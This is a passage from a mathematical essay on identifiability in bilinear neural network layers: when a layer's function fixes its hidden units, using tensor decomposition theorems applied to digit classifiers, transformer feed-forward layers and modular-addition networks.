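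Generic weights of this size satisfy Kruskal's condition, since the k-ranks add up to 10 + 512 + 512 = 1,034 and the theorem requires 1,026. This would be enough to determine the hidden units if the two projections had separate inputs, but both take the same embedded image. The earlier criterion for shared inputs does not apply, because it requires at least as many outputs as units.

### Units as double eigenvalues

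Jennrich's method, which compares two slices of the weight tensor, has a counterpart for the function tensor. Suppose that

- all 2R input vectors w_h and v_h are linearly independent;
- no two output vectors p_h are parallel.

We choose two random output directions u and u′ and contract the function tensor with each. This gives the symmetric matrices

Q = Σ_h (u·p_h) M_h and Q′ = Σ_h (u′·p_h) M_h,

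where M_h = ½(w_hv_hᵀ + v_hw_hᵀ) is the matrix of unit h. First let d = 2R, so that the input vectors form a basis. In this basis, Q and Q′ consist of one 2 × 2 block for each unit, and the two blocks of unit h differ only by the factor

λ_h = (u′·p_h)/(u·p_h).

The matrix Q′Q⁻¹ therefore multiplies both w_h and v_h by λ_h. No two output vectors are parallel, so the λ_h are all different with probability one. Each unit then corresponds to an eigenvalue of multiplicity two, whose eigenspace is the plane spanned by w_h and v_h.

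The planes determine the units. Because the planes are independent, there is only one way to split each output into a sum of quadratic forms, one per plane. The forms on the plane of unit h are all multiples of (w_h·x)(v_h·x), in the proportions p_h. This product factors in only one way, so we recover w_h, v_h and p_h.

Any other layer with R units and the same function gives the same Q and Q′. Since Q has rank 2R, the input vectors of the other layer must also be independent. The two input vectors of each of its units therefore span a plane on which Q′Q⁻¹ multiplies by a constant. Each eigenvalue occurs only twice, so the two layers have the same planes and therefore the same units. If d is larger than 2R, the same argument works on the space spanned by the columns of Q.

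The earlier layer with outputs x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ is a small example. If we use the two outputs themselves as Q and Q′, then Q′Q⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1, 1, 2 and 2. Its two eigenspaces correspond to the first two coordinates and the last two, which separates x₁x₂ from x₃x₄.

The condition on the output vectors is necessary at any width, because we can mix two units with parallel output vectors just as we can mix units in a layer with one output. Two units in a trained classifier would have parallel output vectors if, for example, both affected only the digit 5.

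With 512 inputs, at most 512 input vectors can be independent, so the argument covers up to 256 units. No argument could cover more for a layer with only two outputs. Its function has 262,656 coefficients, and each unit has 1,024 parameters after removing rescaling, so 257 units have more parameters than the function has coefficients. To go beyond 256 units, we must use more than two outputs together.

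### Results on block terms

A hidden unit with a shared input is what the tensor literature calls a block term, the outer product of a vector and a matrix of rank L, where L is 2 in this case. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* recalls a general theorem that includes the double-eigenvalue result as a special case. The theorem allows matrices of any rank, and each term appears as an eigenvalue that occurs L times. It applies to every tensor that meets its conditions, so it covers symmetric matrices. These conditions again limit R to 256.

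A second theorem in the paper resembles Kruskal's but counts whole blocks. For generic weights, any 256 units have independent input vectors, so the two input modes contribute 256 each. The condition becomes

10 + 256 + 256 ≥ 2R + 2,

which allows up to 260 units. By itself, the theorem then determines only the output vectors, because there are fewer outputs than units. But once we know the output vectors, we can choose two output directions orthogonal to eight of them. Eight units drop out, and at most 252 remain. Their input vectors are independent, so the double-eigenvalue argument identifies them. Repeating this with a different set of eight identifies the rest, which extends the result for generic weights from 256 to 260 units.

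The paper's generic theorems don't apply to shared inputs. They assume that the column space and row space of each matrix are chosen independently, but a hidden unit's matrix is symmetric, so the two spaces are the same. Symmetric matrices have measure zero among the matrices in the theorems, so every symmetric matrix could be an exception. Even without requiring symmetry, none of these theorems covers more than 256 terms for ten outputs and 512 inputs.

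Yang (2013), in *On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions*, also chooses the two sides independently. For these dimensions, the conditions that guarantee a single decomposition again cover at most 256 terms. A weaker condition would allow 512 terms, but it guarantees only that there are finitely many decompositions.

That weaker condition does not guarantee uniqueness in general. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* considers 2 × 7 × 8 tensors that are sums of three block terms with matrices of rank 3. Yang's condition holds, and the terms have 111 parameters, one fewer than the tensor's 112 entries. Yet a generic tensor of this form has at least a two-parameter family of decompositions. For each term, there is an output direction in which that term drops out. The other two terms then leave a matrix of rank at most 6, although a generic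 7 × 8 matrix has rank 7. Each of these three directions imposes one condition on the tensor, so the possible tensors fill at most 109 dimensions, two fewer than the number of parameters.

### Layers with 512 units

The digit classifier's function has 1,313,280 coefficients and each unit has 1,032 parameters, so parameter counting gives an upper limit of 1,272 identifiable units. Counting alone doesn't prove that units within this limit are identified, but a different argument proves it for 512 generic units.

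The argument uses small changes to the units, as Chiantini and Ottaviani did for ordinary tensors. Yang states their criterion in a form that works for terms of any algebraic kind, including hidden units with a shared input. To first order, changing a unit adds combinations of the following to the function:

- its own product (w·x)(v·x), in any proportions across the outputs;
- any multiple of w·x or v·x by a linear function, in the proportions p.

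As before, it is enough to find one set of R units whose combined first-order changes do not include all the first-order changes of any other unit.

To build such a set, we divide the ten outputs into five pairs and the 512 units into five groups of 102 or 103. Each group feeds only its own pair of outputs, and no two units in a group have parallel output vectors.

For a given pair of outputs, we let unit h of its group multiply a coordinate y_h by a coordinate z_h, with different coordinates for every unit. The group uses at most 206 of the 512 coordinates, and we call the rest t₁, t₂ and so on. Every unit outside the group multiplies two different t's, and no two of these units use the same two. On this pair of outputs, the combined first-order changes contain no t_i², and they contain y_ht_i, z_ht_i, y_h² and z_h² only in the proportions p_h.

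Suppose another unit, with input vectors w and v, feeds this pair in the proportions u, and all its first-order changes are among the combined ones. Its changes include (w·x)t_i for every i. If w·x contained t_i, this product would contain t_i², so w·x can contain only y's and z's. If it contains y_h or z_h, u must be parallel to p_h, which is possible for only one h. The same reasoning applies to v·x, so both factors are combinations of the same y_h and z_h.

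The further unit's changes also include its own product in each output separately. Since y_h² and z_h² are available only in the proportions p_h, the product cannot contain them and must be a multiple of y_hz_h, the product of unit h. The same calculation to first order shows that no other suitable unit lies arbitrarily close to unit h, so the property still holds after small changes to the input vectors, and therefore for generic ones.

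We can repeat this for each pair of outputs, choosing new coordinates each time. Generic input vectors then satisfy the requirement for all five pairs at once. A further unit that fed two pairs would need the same product as a unit from each of the two groups, which is impossible because different units have different products. Any further unit that meets the conditions must therefore be one of the original 512. By the criterion, generic units are identified.

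The same construction works with 234 units in each group. They use 468 coordinates and leave 44, which form 946 different pairs, enough for the 936 units in the other groups. For 512 inputs and ten outputs, the results for generic weights are:

| Hidden units | Are they identified for generic weights? |
|---|---|
| Up to 256 | Yes, and rank calculations can confirm it for particular weights |
| 257 to 1,170 | Yes |
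| 1,171 to 1,272 | Expected from parameter counting, but not proved |
| 1,273 or more | No, the function has infinitely many sets of units |

The result does not show whether the weights of a trained layer with 512 units are an exception. They might be, for example because weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training.

### Softmax and the ninth output

Adding the same number to all ten logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If we know only the probabilities, we can therefore recover the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. The classifier then has nine effective outputs, for example each of the first nine logits minus the tenth.

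A unit that adds equally to every logit does not affect the probabilities. Two units can have output vectors that are not parallel but become parallel once we subtract each vector's average entry from it. We can mix such units without changing any probability.

With nine outputs, parameter counting allows up to 1,146 units instead of 1,272. The double-eigenvalue argument still covers 256 units, since it needs only two outputs, and the argument for generic weights still covers 512. We use four pairs of outputs and leave the ninth output without units of its own. To show that no further unit can feed the ninth output, we choose every original unit to be a product of two different coordinates. The ninth output can then change only by sums of these products, while a further unit would require a square. With 236 units in each of four groups, this construction covers up to 944 units.

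A classifier with two classes has only one effective output, because its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Pearce and colleagues decomposed this difference for a model that had to decide whether an image resembled a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector alone was enough for the task. But if such a model has at least two hidden units, its probabilities never determine those units, however clear the eigenvectors are.

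### What the experiments measured

Pearce and colleagues tested whether training finds similar eigenvectors each time. They trained digit classifiers of several sizes and reported results from five runs. By default, they used the AdamW optimiser with weight decay and added random noise to the images. For each digit, they ordered the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues and compared those in the same position across models of the same size. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, generally higher in larger models.

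They also kept only the largest eigenvalues for each digit and measured the accuracy of the resulting model. With a handful of eigenvectors, accuracy fell by about 0.01%. In an earlier experiment, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with dimension 300, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy.

The earlier experiment also compared models of different sizes. It translated all eigenvectors into pixel patterns, then searched other models for the closest match to each positive eigenvector of the 300-dimensional model. For models of the same size, the similarity was around 0.9 for roughly the first five eigenvectors of each digit. Even a model with dimension 30 had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors. High similarities are easier to get by choosing the closest match than by comparing eigenvectors by position, but the later experiment found high similarities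 by position too.

These results are good evidence that separate training runs find similar patterns for recognising digits. They do not test whether a layer's function determines its hidden units, because the runs produce different functions, which may have different hidden units even if each function determines its own. Classifiers with equal accuracy can still compute different functions. Even if they choose the same digit for every test image, they can give different logits and disagree on inputs that don't look like digits.

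Even if the functions were equal, comparing eigenvectors would not settle the question, because it could not distinguish the earlier layers ab, ac and bc. Removing small eigenvalues changes the function and tests only whether the new function still classifies digits well, so it does not test the units either.

Pearce and colleagues mention the "large degeneracy of weights with the same performance" when they discuss regularisation. This degeneracy is broader than the one at issue here, because it includes networks that compute different functions but perform equally well.

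A direct experiment would train a second layer of the same width to reproduce a trained layer's logits on random input vectors as well as digits. The similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues could quantify how close the two functions are. If the functions became equal while the units remained different, the function would not determine the units. If every attempt produced the same units, that would support the claim that the function determines them but not prove it, since training might fail to find the alternatives.

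## A transformer layer with four hidden units per input dimension

The feed-forward layers of a transformer usually have several times as many hidden units as inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear feed-forward layers on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The model has about 33 million parameters, and each bilinear layer has 512 inputs, 512 outputs, 2,048 hidden units and no biases. Transformers of this type rescale each vector to a fixed length before it enters such a layer. Because f(cx) = c²f(x), the layer's outputs for vectors of that length determine its outputs for vectors of every other length.

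One of these layers helps the model handle negation. Pearce and colleagues studied an output direction that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. The symmetric matrix for this direction has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. A single hidden unit also gives one eigenvalue of each sign, so one unit that multiplies a negation signal by a sentiment signal could compute most of this output. The layer might instead spread the computation over hundreds of its 2,048 units. If the layer's function determines its hidden units, it also determines which of these is the case; otherwise, the answer depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach.

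None of the earlier results settle this case. Kruskal's theorem covers at most 767 units, even for the weight tensor. As Tarasov and colleagues note, its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so exceeding that limit doesn't show whether the units are determined. The generic results for wider layers assume separate inputs. For shared inputs, the trisecant lemma requires at least as many outputs as units, and the construction for the digit classifier went only up to 1,170 units.

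### How a parameter count can mislead

Without rescaling, the number of parameters of a hidden unit in this layer is

N = m + 2d − 2 = 1,534.

The function tensor has 131,328 independent entries for each of the 512 outputs, or 67,239,936 in total. Each hidden unit has 1,534 free parameters, so a layer could have up to 43,833 units before its parameters outnumbered these entries. The TinyStories layer has 2,048 units and about 3.1 million free parameters, less than 5% of the number of entries.

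As in the earlier cases, the coefficients may not determine the parameters even when there are at least as many coefficients as parameters. A layer with one output, seven inputs and two units has 26 parameters, and its function has 28 coefficients. But, as we saw, two such units always belong to a four-dimensional family with the same function, so the set of possible functions has only 22 dimensions.

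The same can happen with separate inputs and several outputs. A layer with four entries in each input, three outputs and five units has 45 parameters, fewer than the 48 entries in its weight tensor. But in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, Chiantini and colleagues list this size among the exceptions to the count and report that a generic tensor of this kind has infinitely many decompositions.

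### Secant varieties and Terracini's lemma

To find out when the count is right, we need the true dimension of the set of functions that R units can compute. Let L be the space of all function tensors of a given size, and let V be the set of tensors in L that a single hidden unit can produce. V is a curved set of dimension N. A layer with R units computes a sum of R elements of V.

Geometers call the set of all such sums, together with their limits, the R-th secant variety of V. Its expected dimension is the smaller of RN and the dimension of L. If the true dimension is lower, V is called R-defective, and a generic function has infinitely many sets of R units. If V is not R-defective and RN is at most the dimension of L, a generic function has only finitely many.

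Terracini's lemma lets us compute this dimension with linear algebra. The tangent space of a unit contains all first-order changes to its term. According to the lemma, the tangent space of the secant variety at a generic sum is the span of the R units' tangent spaces. The dimension is therefore RN exactly when these tangent spaces are independent. Otherwise, we can change some units and cancel the effect, to first order, by changing others.

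The layer with one output and seven inputs has such an overlap. Suppose its units compute ab and ce, where a, b, c and e are independent linear functions of the input. The tangent space of the first unit consists of all forms aℓ + bℓ′, for any linear functions ℓ and ℓ′, and that of the second consists of all forms cℓ + eℓ′. Each has 13 dimensions. They overlap in the four dimensions spanned by ac, ae, bc and be, so together they span 13 + 13 − 4 = 22 dimensions. These four shared directions are the four ways of mixing two units that we found earlier.

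If the layer has a second output and the two units' output vectors, p₁ and p₂, are not parallel, the forms aℓ + bℓ′ appear in the outputs only in the proportions given by p₁, and the forms cℓ + eℓ′ only in those given by p₂. Changing a unit's output vector adds only multiples of that unit's own product, ab or ce, in other proportions. The two tangent spaces no longer share any nonzero direction.

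### Why overlaps cannot start early

Checking 2,048 tangent spaces by hand is impossible, but a general theorem does the work. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of Invariant Secant Varieties*, proved that V has no defect for any number of terms up to

dim L / N − N,

provided that three conditions hold:

- V is a single piece, not a union of smaller varieties;
- a group of invertible linear maps of L takes V to itself;
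- no subspace of L, apart from zero and L itself, is preserved by the whole group.

A space with the last property is called irreducible.

The proof tracks how tangent spaces overlap as the layer grows. For k generic units and one extra unit, the overlap is the number of dimensions that the extra unit's tangent space shares with the span of the other k tangent spaces. This number starts at zero, never decreases as k grows, and cannot exceed N.

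Suppose the overlap is already nonzero and adding another generic unit leaves it the same size. Then we can exchange one of the k units for the new one without changing the overlap, and we can replace all k this way, one at a time. The overlap therefore lies in the span of the tangent spaces for every generic choice of k units. The directions common to all these spans form a subspace that the group preserves. This subspace isn't zero, so it must be all of L by irreducibility, and the k units already fill L.

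Once an overlap appears, each additional unit must therefore enlarge it by at least one dimension until the units fill L, which takes at most N more units. Filling L requires at least dim L / N units, so the overlap cannot appear with fewer than dim L / N − N units.

Bilinear layers satisfy all three conditions. V is a single piece because p, w and v can vary freely. We use the group of all invertible changes of the output and input coordinates, with the same input change applied to both projections. These maps turn every hidden unit into another hidden unit.

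To check irreducibility, suppose a preserved subspace contains some nonzero function. By rescaling the input and output coordinates separately and taking linear combinations, we can isolate one of its terms, such as x₁x₂ in the first output. If the term is a square, such as x₁², replacing x₁ by x₁ + x₂ produces a mixed term, which we can isolate the same way. Further changes of coordinates turn x₁x₂ into the product of any two independent linear functions, times any nonzero output vector. These products span L, so the subspace is all of L.

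This argument would fail for the space of weight tensors. If both projections must use the same change of coordinates, that change preserves the smaller subspace of tensors with symmetric slices. The theorem applies to the function tensor because its slices have no antisymmetric part.

For the TinyStories layer, dim L / N is slightly more than 43,833, and subtracting 1,534 leaves 42,299. For up to 42,299 hidden units, generic units have independent tangent spaces, so only finitely many sets of units produce the layer's function.

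### From finitely many sets to one

The layer with three inputs, two outputs and two units also had finitely many sets of units, but there were three of them. Massarenti and Mella (2024), in *Bronowski's Conjecture and the Identifiability of Projective Varieties*, give conditions under which only one set remains. Generic sums of R terms have a single decomposition if

- R + 1 terms have no more parameters than L has dimensions, so (R + 1)N ≤ dim L;
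- V is not (R + 1)-defective;
- only finitely many terms, up to scale, share the tangent space of a generic term.

The three-input example shows why the theorem requires that R + 1 terms have no defect, not just R. With ten outputs, two units have 28 parameters and their functions fill 28 dimensions, so there is no defect, yet three sets of units still give the same function. With a third unit, the coefficients of the ten outputs form a 10 × 6 matrix of rank at most 3, because each output is a combination of three products. Such matrices fill only 3(10 + 6 − 3) = 39 dimensions, while three units have 42 parameters. Three units therefore have a defect, so the theorem doesn't apply to two.

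Massarenti and Mella also show that the condition on the number of parameters is necessary. A generic sum of nine sixth powers of linear functions in three variables has two decompositions, although neither nine nor ten terms have a defect. Nine terms have 27 parameters, fewer than the 28 coefficients, but ten would have 30, so the theorem excludes sums of nine.

The condition on tangent spaces separates layers with one output from all others. The tangent space of a unit consists of all functions

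p′(w·x)(v·x) + p(w′·x)(v·x) + p(w·x)(v′·x).

Suppose there are at least two outputs. Contracting this tangent space with an output direction u leaves only multiples of (w·x)(v·x) if u is orthogonal to p, and a space of 2d − 1 dimensions otherwise. The directions that leave only one dimension determine p up to scale, and the polynomials that remain determine (w·x)(v·x) up to scale. Two units therefore share a tangent space only if their terms are multiples of each other.

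With one output, the tangent space consists of all forms (w′·x)(v·x) + (w·x)(v′·x). This space depends only on the plane spanned by w and v. For example, xy, (x + y)(x − y) and infinitely many other products have the same tangent space.

Massarenti and Mella prove that the condition cannot be dropped, using terms that are themselves sums of simpler terms. A layer with one output is an example. Each of its units computes a difference of two squares, and the squares of different units can exchange partners:

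(y₁² − z₁²) + (y₂² − z₂²) = (y₁² − z₂²) + (y₂² − z₁²).

Both sides are sums of two products, but the products differ. With several outputs, the two squares from one unit contribute to the outputs in the same proportions p, so re-pairing the squares of two units would give the wrong outputs unless the units' output vectors are parallel.

A generic layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs satisfies all the conditions up to R = 42,298, because R + 1 is then 42,299. So its units are identified at every width up to 42,298, more than twenty times the width of the TinyStories layer. Both theorems are about complex numbers but, like the earlier generic results, also apply to real layers.

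This bound comes from applying the two theorems and is not a published result on bilinear layers. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti apply their theorem to cases such as products of three or more linear factors, but not to products of two factors with an output vector. Usevich and colleagues prove theorems about networks, but the hidden units in those networks raise a single projection to a power.

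### Other sizes

Pearce and colleagues also trained bilinear versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on web text. The models have 162 and 335 million parameters. These totals fit the usual GPT-2 widths of 768 and 1,024 inputs, with four hidden units per input. In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers. Its feed-forward layers have 2,048 inputs and 5,632 hidden units. All four models are far inside the range where generic units are identified:

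| Model | Inputs and outputs (d = m) | Hidden units | Kruskal's limit for separate inputs | Generic units identified up to | Limit from parameter counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 512 | 2,048 | 767 | 42,298 | 43,833 |
| GPT-2 small size | 768 | 3,072 | 1,151 | 96,214 | 98,517 |
| GPT-2 medium size | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,535 | 171,976 | 175,047 |
| TinyLlama, converted | 2,048 | 5,632 | 3,071 | 693,476 | 699,619 |

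When a layer has as many outputs as inputs (m = d), parameter counting limits the number of identifiable hidden units to about d²/6, and the theorems fall short of that limit by about 3d units. The relative gap shrinks as layers grow, but it matters in small layers. With four units per input, the theorems cover every such layer with at least 41 inputs. With 22 inputs or fewer, the units have more parameters than the function has coefficients, so the function never determines them.

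For 23 to 40 inputs, the theorems alone leave the question open. A computer could settle it for each size by finding one example of 4d + 1 units with independent tangent spaces, since generic units would then have independent tangent spaces too. The largest matrix in these calculations would have 32,800 rows.

The theorems are also weak when there are few outputs. For the digit classifier, with 512 inputs and ten outputs, dim L / N is about 1,272 and N is 1,032. The two theorems therefore cover only 239 units, fewer than the 256 covered by the double-eigenvalue argument. The explicit construction with pairs of outputs does much better for this classifier.

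### Testing a trained layer

These generic results may not hold for trained weights. The negation direction shows some structure, since its two large eigenvalues are outliers when Pearce and colleagues compare its eigenvalues with those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. Such structure doesn't by itself prevent the units from being identified, but it is a reason to test the actual weights.

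Exceptional weights are at least unstable. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* points out that, where generic decompositions are unique, any tensor with several decompositions is arbitrarily close to tensors that have only one. The same holds for bilinear layers, so adding a little random noise to the weights of the TinyStories layer would make its units identified with probability one, even if the original units were not. But any alternative units for the original function would still compute nearly the same function as the new layer.

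The most direct test is the Jacobian test described earlier for stacks. In a single layer, the columns of the Jacobian are the tangent directions of the units, excluding those that only rescale. For the TinyStories layer, the Jacobian has 2,048 × 1,534 = 3,141,632 columns and 67,239,936 rows. If its columns are linearly independent, no continuous family of other units with the same function passes through the trained weights.

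Written out in full, the matrix would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries. A smaller matrix with the same rank contains the inner products between all pairs of columns. One can compute these from ordinary dot products, because the inner product of two hidden units' terms is

½(p·p′)[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)],

and the tangent directions are sums of similar terms. The smaller matrix still has about ten trillion entries, or 40 terabytes at four bytes each. Iterative methods could estimate its smallest eigenvalue without storing it.

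Rounding errors make it hard to tell whether a very small eigenvalue is zero. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* avoids rounding errors by computing ranks modulo a prime, usually 127, as Dao and Rodriguez do for squaring networks. The same method would work in principle for a trained layer, because computers store its weights as binary fractions, which have exact values modulo an odd prime.

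The Jacobian test cannot detect isolated alternatives, such as layers ac and bc for layer ab. The algorithm in that paper therefore has a second step, designed for ordinary rank-one terms. It builds on the criterion of Chiantini and Ottaviani, which requires that the span of the given terms' tangent spaces not contain the tangent space of any other term. The algorithm first finds the linear equations that define the span, then computes the rank of a matrix of second derivatives, the stacked Hessian. If the rank is the highest possible, no other terms with tangent spaces in the span lie arbitrarily close to the given ones, which is enough to prove uniqueness for generic terms.

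The paper reports running both steps on random terms for 75,993 tensor sizes with up to 15,000 entries. The function tensor of the TinyStories layer is about 4,500 times larger than the largest of these. Applying the second step to it would also require adapting the equations to hidden units with a shared input, and would involve about 64 million equations.

For particular weights, both steps can succeed even though another set of hidden units computes the same function. The paper's example translates into a layer with separate inputs. Suppose six units use only four dimensions of each input and of the output, in a layer that has at least six of each. Over the complex numbers, a generic function of this kind has two sets of units, like the 4 × 4 × 4 tensors of rank 6 mentioned earlier. Nearby functions in the larger layer generically have only one set of units, and both steps succeed. They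 miss the second set because the space of functions crosses itself at this point, and the rank calculations examine only one of the two sheets that meet there.

Ruling this out requires showing that the function is not at such a singular point. The paper does this by rearranging the tensor into large matrices and calculating their ranks. For 9 × 9 × 9 tensors, the complete test can certify almost all decompositions with up to 15 terms, compared with 12 for Kruskal's theorem. But for a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor, the size of these matrices limits the test to at most 1,024 terms, half the number of hidden units in the TinyStories layer.

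Chiantini and colleagues call a uniqueness test for particular decompositions effective if it certifies that generic decompositions are unique. Kruskal's condition is effective for every number of terms in its range. Certain small symmetric tensors are the only cases in which they know of effective tests for every number of terms at which generic decompositions are unique.

Chiantini and colleagues also note that Kruskal's condition proves more than is needed for a single layer. Multiplying a unit's output vector by a nonzero number doesn't change any k-rank, so the condition holds either for all layers that differ only in such factors or for none of them. If just one of these layers has an alternative set of units, the condition fails for all of them. The researchers suggest that a test that takes the sizes of the contributions into account might work for more terms, but know of no such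 test.

### Layers with a nonlinear gate

Most deployed models use SwiGLU layers instead of purely bilinear ones. In a SwiGLU layer, the number a = w_h·x first passes through the function

a·sigmoid(βa),

where β is usually 1, and the result then multiplies v_h·x. The layer's function is not a polynomial, so it has no function tensor and the theorems above do not apply to it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name the same restriction as the main limitation of their similarity measure. They argue that polynomial models would still be useful as test beds for interpretability if they turned out to perform worse than standard ones.

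Pearce and colleagues used the parameter β to convert TinyLlama to bilinear layers. At β = 0 the sigmoid always equals ½, so the layer is bilinear. They lowered β from 1 to 0 during the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning and then trained on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy fine-tuned without changing β, and the difference was still shrinking. The theorems apply to bilinear layers, but fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the converted layers may not have the same units as the originals.

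A Taylor expansion does give some information about SwiGLU layers without biases. For β = 1 and small a,

a·sigmoid(a) = a/2 + a²/4 − …,

so the quadratic part of the layer's function is half the function of a bilinear layer with the same weights. If two SwiGLU layers compute the same function, their quadratic parts agree. For generic weights within the limits in the table, the two layers must then have the same units up to the trivial changes of a bilinear layer. The cubic part, ¼ Σ p_h (w_h·x)²(v_h·x), generically rules out swapping w_h with v_h or rescaling w_h. Only reordering the units and rescaling v_h against p_h remain.

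This argument uses the layer's outputs for inputs close to zero. Models such as LLaMA rescale the vector before each feed-forward layer, so their SwiGLU layers never receive such inputs. Unlike in a bilinear layer, the outputs of a SwiGLU layer at one input length don't determine its outputs at all others. The expansion therefore doesn't show whether the outputs a SwiGLU layer produces inside the model determine its units.

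## Layers trained on modular addition and matrix multiplication

A layer that learns an exact rule can be an exception to the generic results, because many different sets of hidden units may compute the rule, even at widths where almost every other function has only one. Some arithmetic examples are small enough to work out in full.

### Multiplying two complex numbers

The product of s + ti and s′ + t′i has real part ss′ − tt′ and imaginary part st′ + ts′. As Jennrich's method showed, a layer with real weights needs at least three hidden units to compute these two outputs. Gauss found that three are enough. His units compute

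ss′, tt′ and (s + t)(s′ + t′).

The real part is ss′ − tt′, and the imaginary part is (s + t)(s′ + t′) − ss′ − tt′.

With separate inputs, each unit has four parameters once rescaling is removed. Three units therefore have 12 parameters, while the weight tensor has only eight entries, so at least four parameters remain free. Spiizer (2026), in *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms*, describes all the three-unit solutions, and they form a family of exactly four dimensions. Three of these dimensions come from the polynomial

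(s + tX)(s′ + t′X) = ss′ + (st′ + ts′)X + tt′X².

The values of the polynomial (s + tX)(s′ + t′X) at any three different numbers X determine its coefficients, which determine both outputs. Each value is a single product, which one unit can compute. Gauss's units use X = 0, X = 1 and X = ∞, where the "value" at infinity is the leading coefficient tt′. With 0, 1 and −1 instead, the units compute ss′, (s + t)(s′ + t′) and (s − t)(s′ − t′), and the imaginary part is half the difference between the last two. The fourth dimension is a rotation, since we can multiply s + ti by any complex number of length one before it reaches the units, then undo the rotation in the output vectors.

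Giving the layer all four numbers as one shared input does not enlarge this family, because with only three units, each unit must still multiply a combination of s and t by a combination of s′ and t′. Spiizer derives this from results by Winograd and Feig.

With complex weights, two units are enough. One multiplies s + ti by s′ + t′i, and the other multiplies s − ti by s′ − t′i. Half the sum of the two products is the real part, and their difference divided by 2i is the imaginary part. The eigenvalues in Jennrich's method, i and −i, are distinct, so these two units are the only possible ones.

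This is consistent with the generic results, because any three units of this size have more parameters than the tensor has entries. A conflict appears when complex multiplication is part of a larger task.

### Addition modulo a prime

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n, where n is an odd prime. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the position of the number and zeros elsewhere. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) writes the task for a bilinear layer with separate inputs x and y. Output c should equal

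Σ_a x_a y_{c−a},

with indices taken modulo n. On one-hot vectors this is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others.

The sum is a cyclic convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into ordinary multiplication. For each frequency r from 0 to n − 1, let

x̂_r = Σ_a x_a e^{2πira/n}.

The transform of the output at frequency r is then x̂_r ŷ_r, so n units with complex weights, one for each frequency, can compute the task. Spiizer proves that these are the only n units that can, up to reordering and rescaling.

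With real weights, frequency 0 still needs only one unit, because x̂_0 is just the sum of the entries of x. The other frequencies come in pairs, r and n − r, whose transforms are complex conjugates. Each pair amounts to one multiplication of complex numbers, which takes three real units. The total is

1 + 3(n − 1)/2 = (3n − 1)/2.

One might hope to save units by letting frequencies share them, but the results of Winograd and Feig rule this out. They also show that in any real layer with exactly this many units, each unit works on a single frequency pair or on frequency 0. The function therefore determines how many units each frequency gets. It does not determine the units themselves, since each pair contributes its own four-dimensional family:

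| n | Units needed with real weights | Kruskal's limit | Generic units identified up to | Dimension of the freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 23 | 34 | 33 | 181 | 44 |
| 97 | 145 | 144 | 3,061 | 192 |
| 113 | 169 | 168 | 4,168 | 224 |

At n = 113, the hidden units of generic layers with separate inputs are identified at widths up to 4,168, but modular addition at width 169 leaves a 224-dimensional family of possible units. The three w vectors for one frequency pair lie in a plane, as do the three v vectors and the three output vectors, so all three k-ranks are 2. Their sum is 6, far below the 340 that Kruskal's theorem requires.

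### Hidden units with arbitrary phases

On one-hot inputs, a unit for frequency r multiplies two cosine waves, cos(θa + φ) and cos(θb + φ′), where θ = 2πr/n. The angles φ and φ′ are its input phases. By the product formula for cosines,

cos(θa + φ) cos(θb + φ′) = ½ cos(θ(a + b) + φ + φ′) + ½ cos(θ(a − b) + φ − φ′).

Only the part with a + b is useful, so the part with a − b has to cancel against other units. In Spiizer's family it cancels because φ − φ′ is the same for all three units, up to half turns, and the output vectors are chosen to match.

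For example, let the φ of the three units be 60° apart, and do the same for φ′. If each unit's output vector is cos(θc + φ + φ′), the three output vectors add up to zero, so the part with a − b disappears. What remains is

¾ cos(θ(a + b − c)),

which contains no phases. We can turn all three φ by one angle and all three φ′ by another, adjust the output vectors, and get the same function. An interpretability claim that a unit handles frequency 7 can therefore be true of the function, while a claim that its phase is 40° describes only one choice of weights.

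In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) studied how such layers learn from very small random weights. They trained on all pairs of numbers, with the two numbers in each pair given as separate inputs. They proved that, with complex weights, each frequency is learned by one unit. The random starting weights determine which unit learns which frequency and when, but if there are n units, the final layer is always the same up to trivial changes.

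The example with real weights has n = 5 and seven units, the minimum. One unit learned frequency 0, and three units learned each of the two frequency pairs, joining one after another. The earlier units in a pair kept changing as later ones joined. The loss fell in steps that match the best possible approximations with one, two and three units, which leave three quarters, one quarter and none of the squared error for that pair. Two units can only approach one quarter, with weights that grow without limit. The trained layer is one member of an eight-dimensional family of layers with the same function, so we cannot determine from the function alone which phases training reached.

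When there are many units per frequency, their phases don't have to be coordinated with one another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a ReLU network in which each unit has independent random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum. The probability that the network answers correctly approaches one as the number of units grows. The same choice of phases works for a bilinear layer, because the unwanted cosines average to zero across units.

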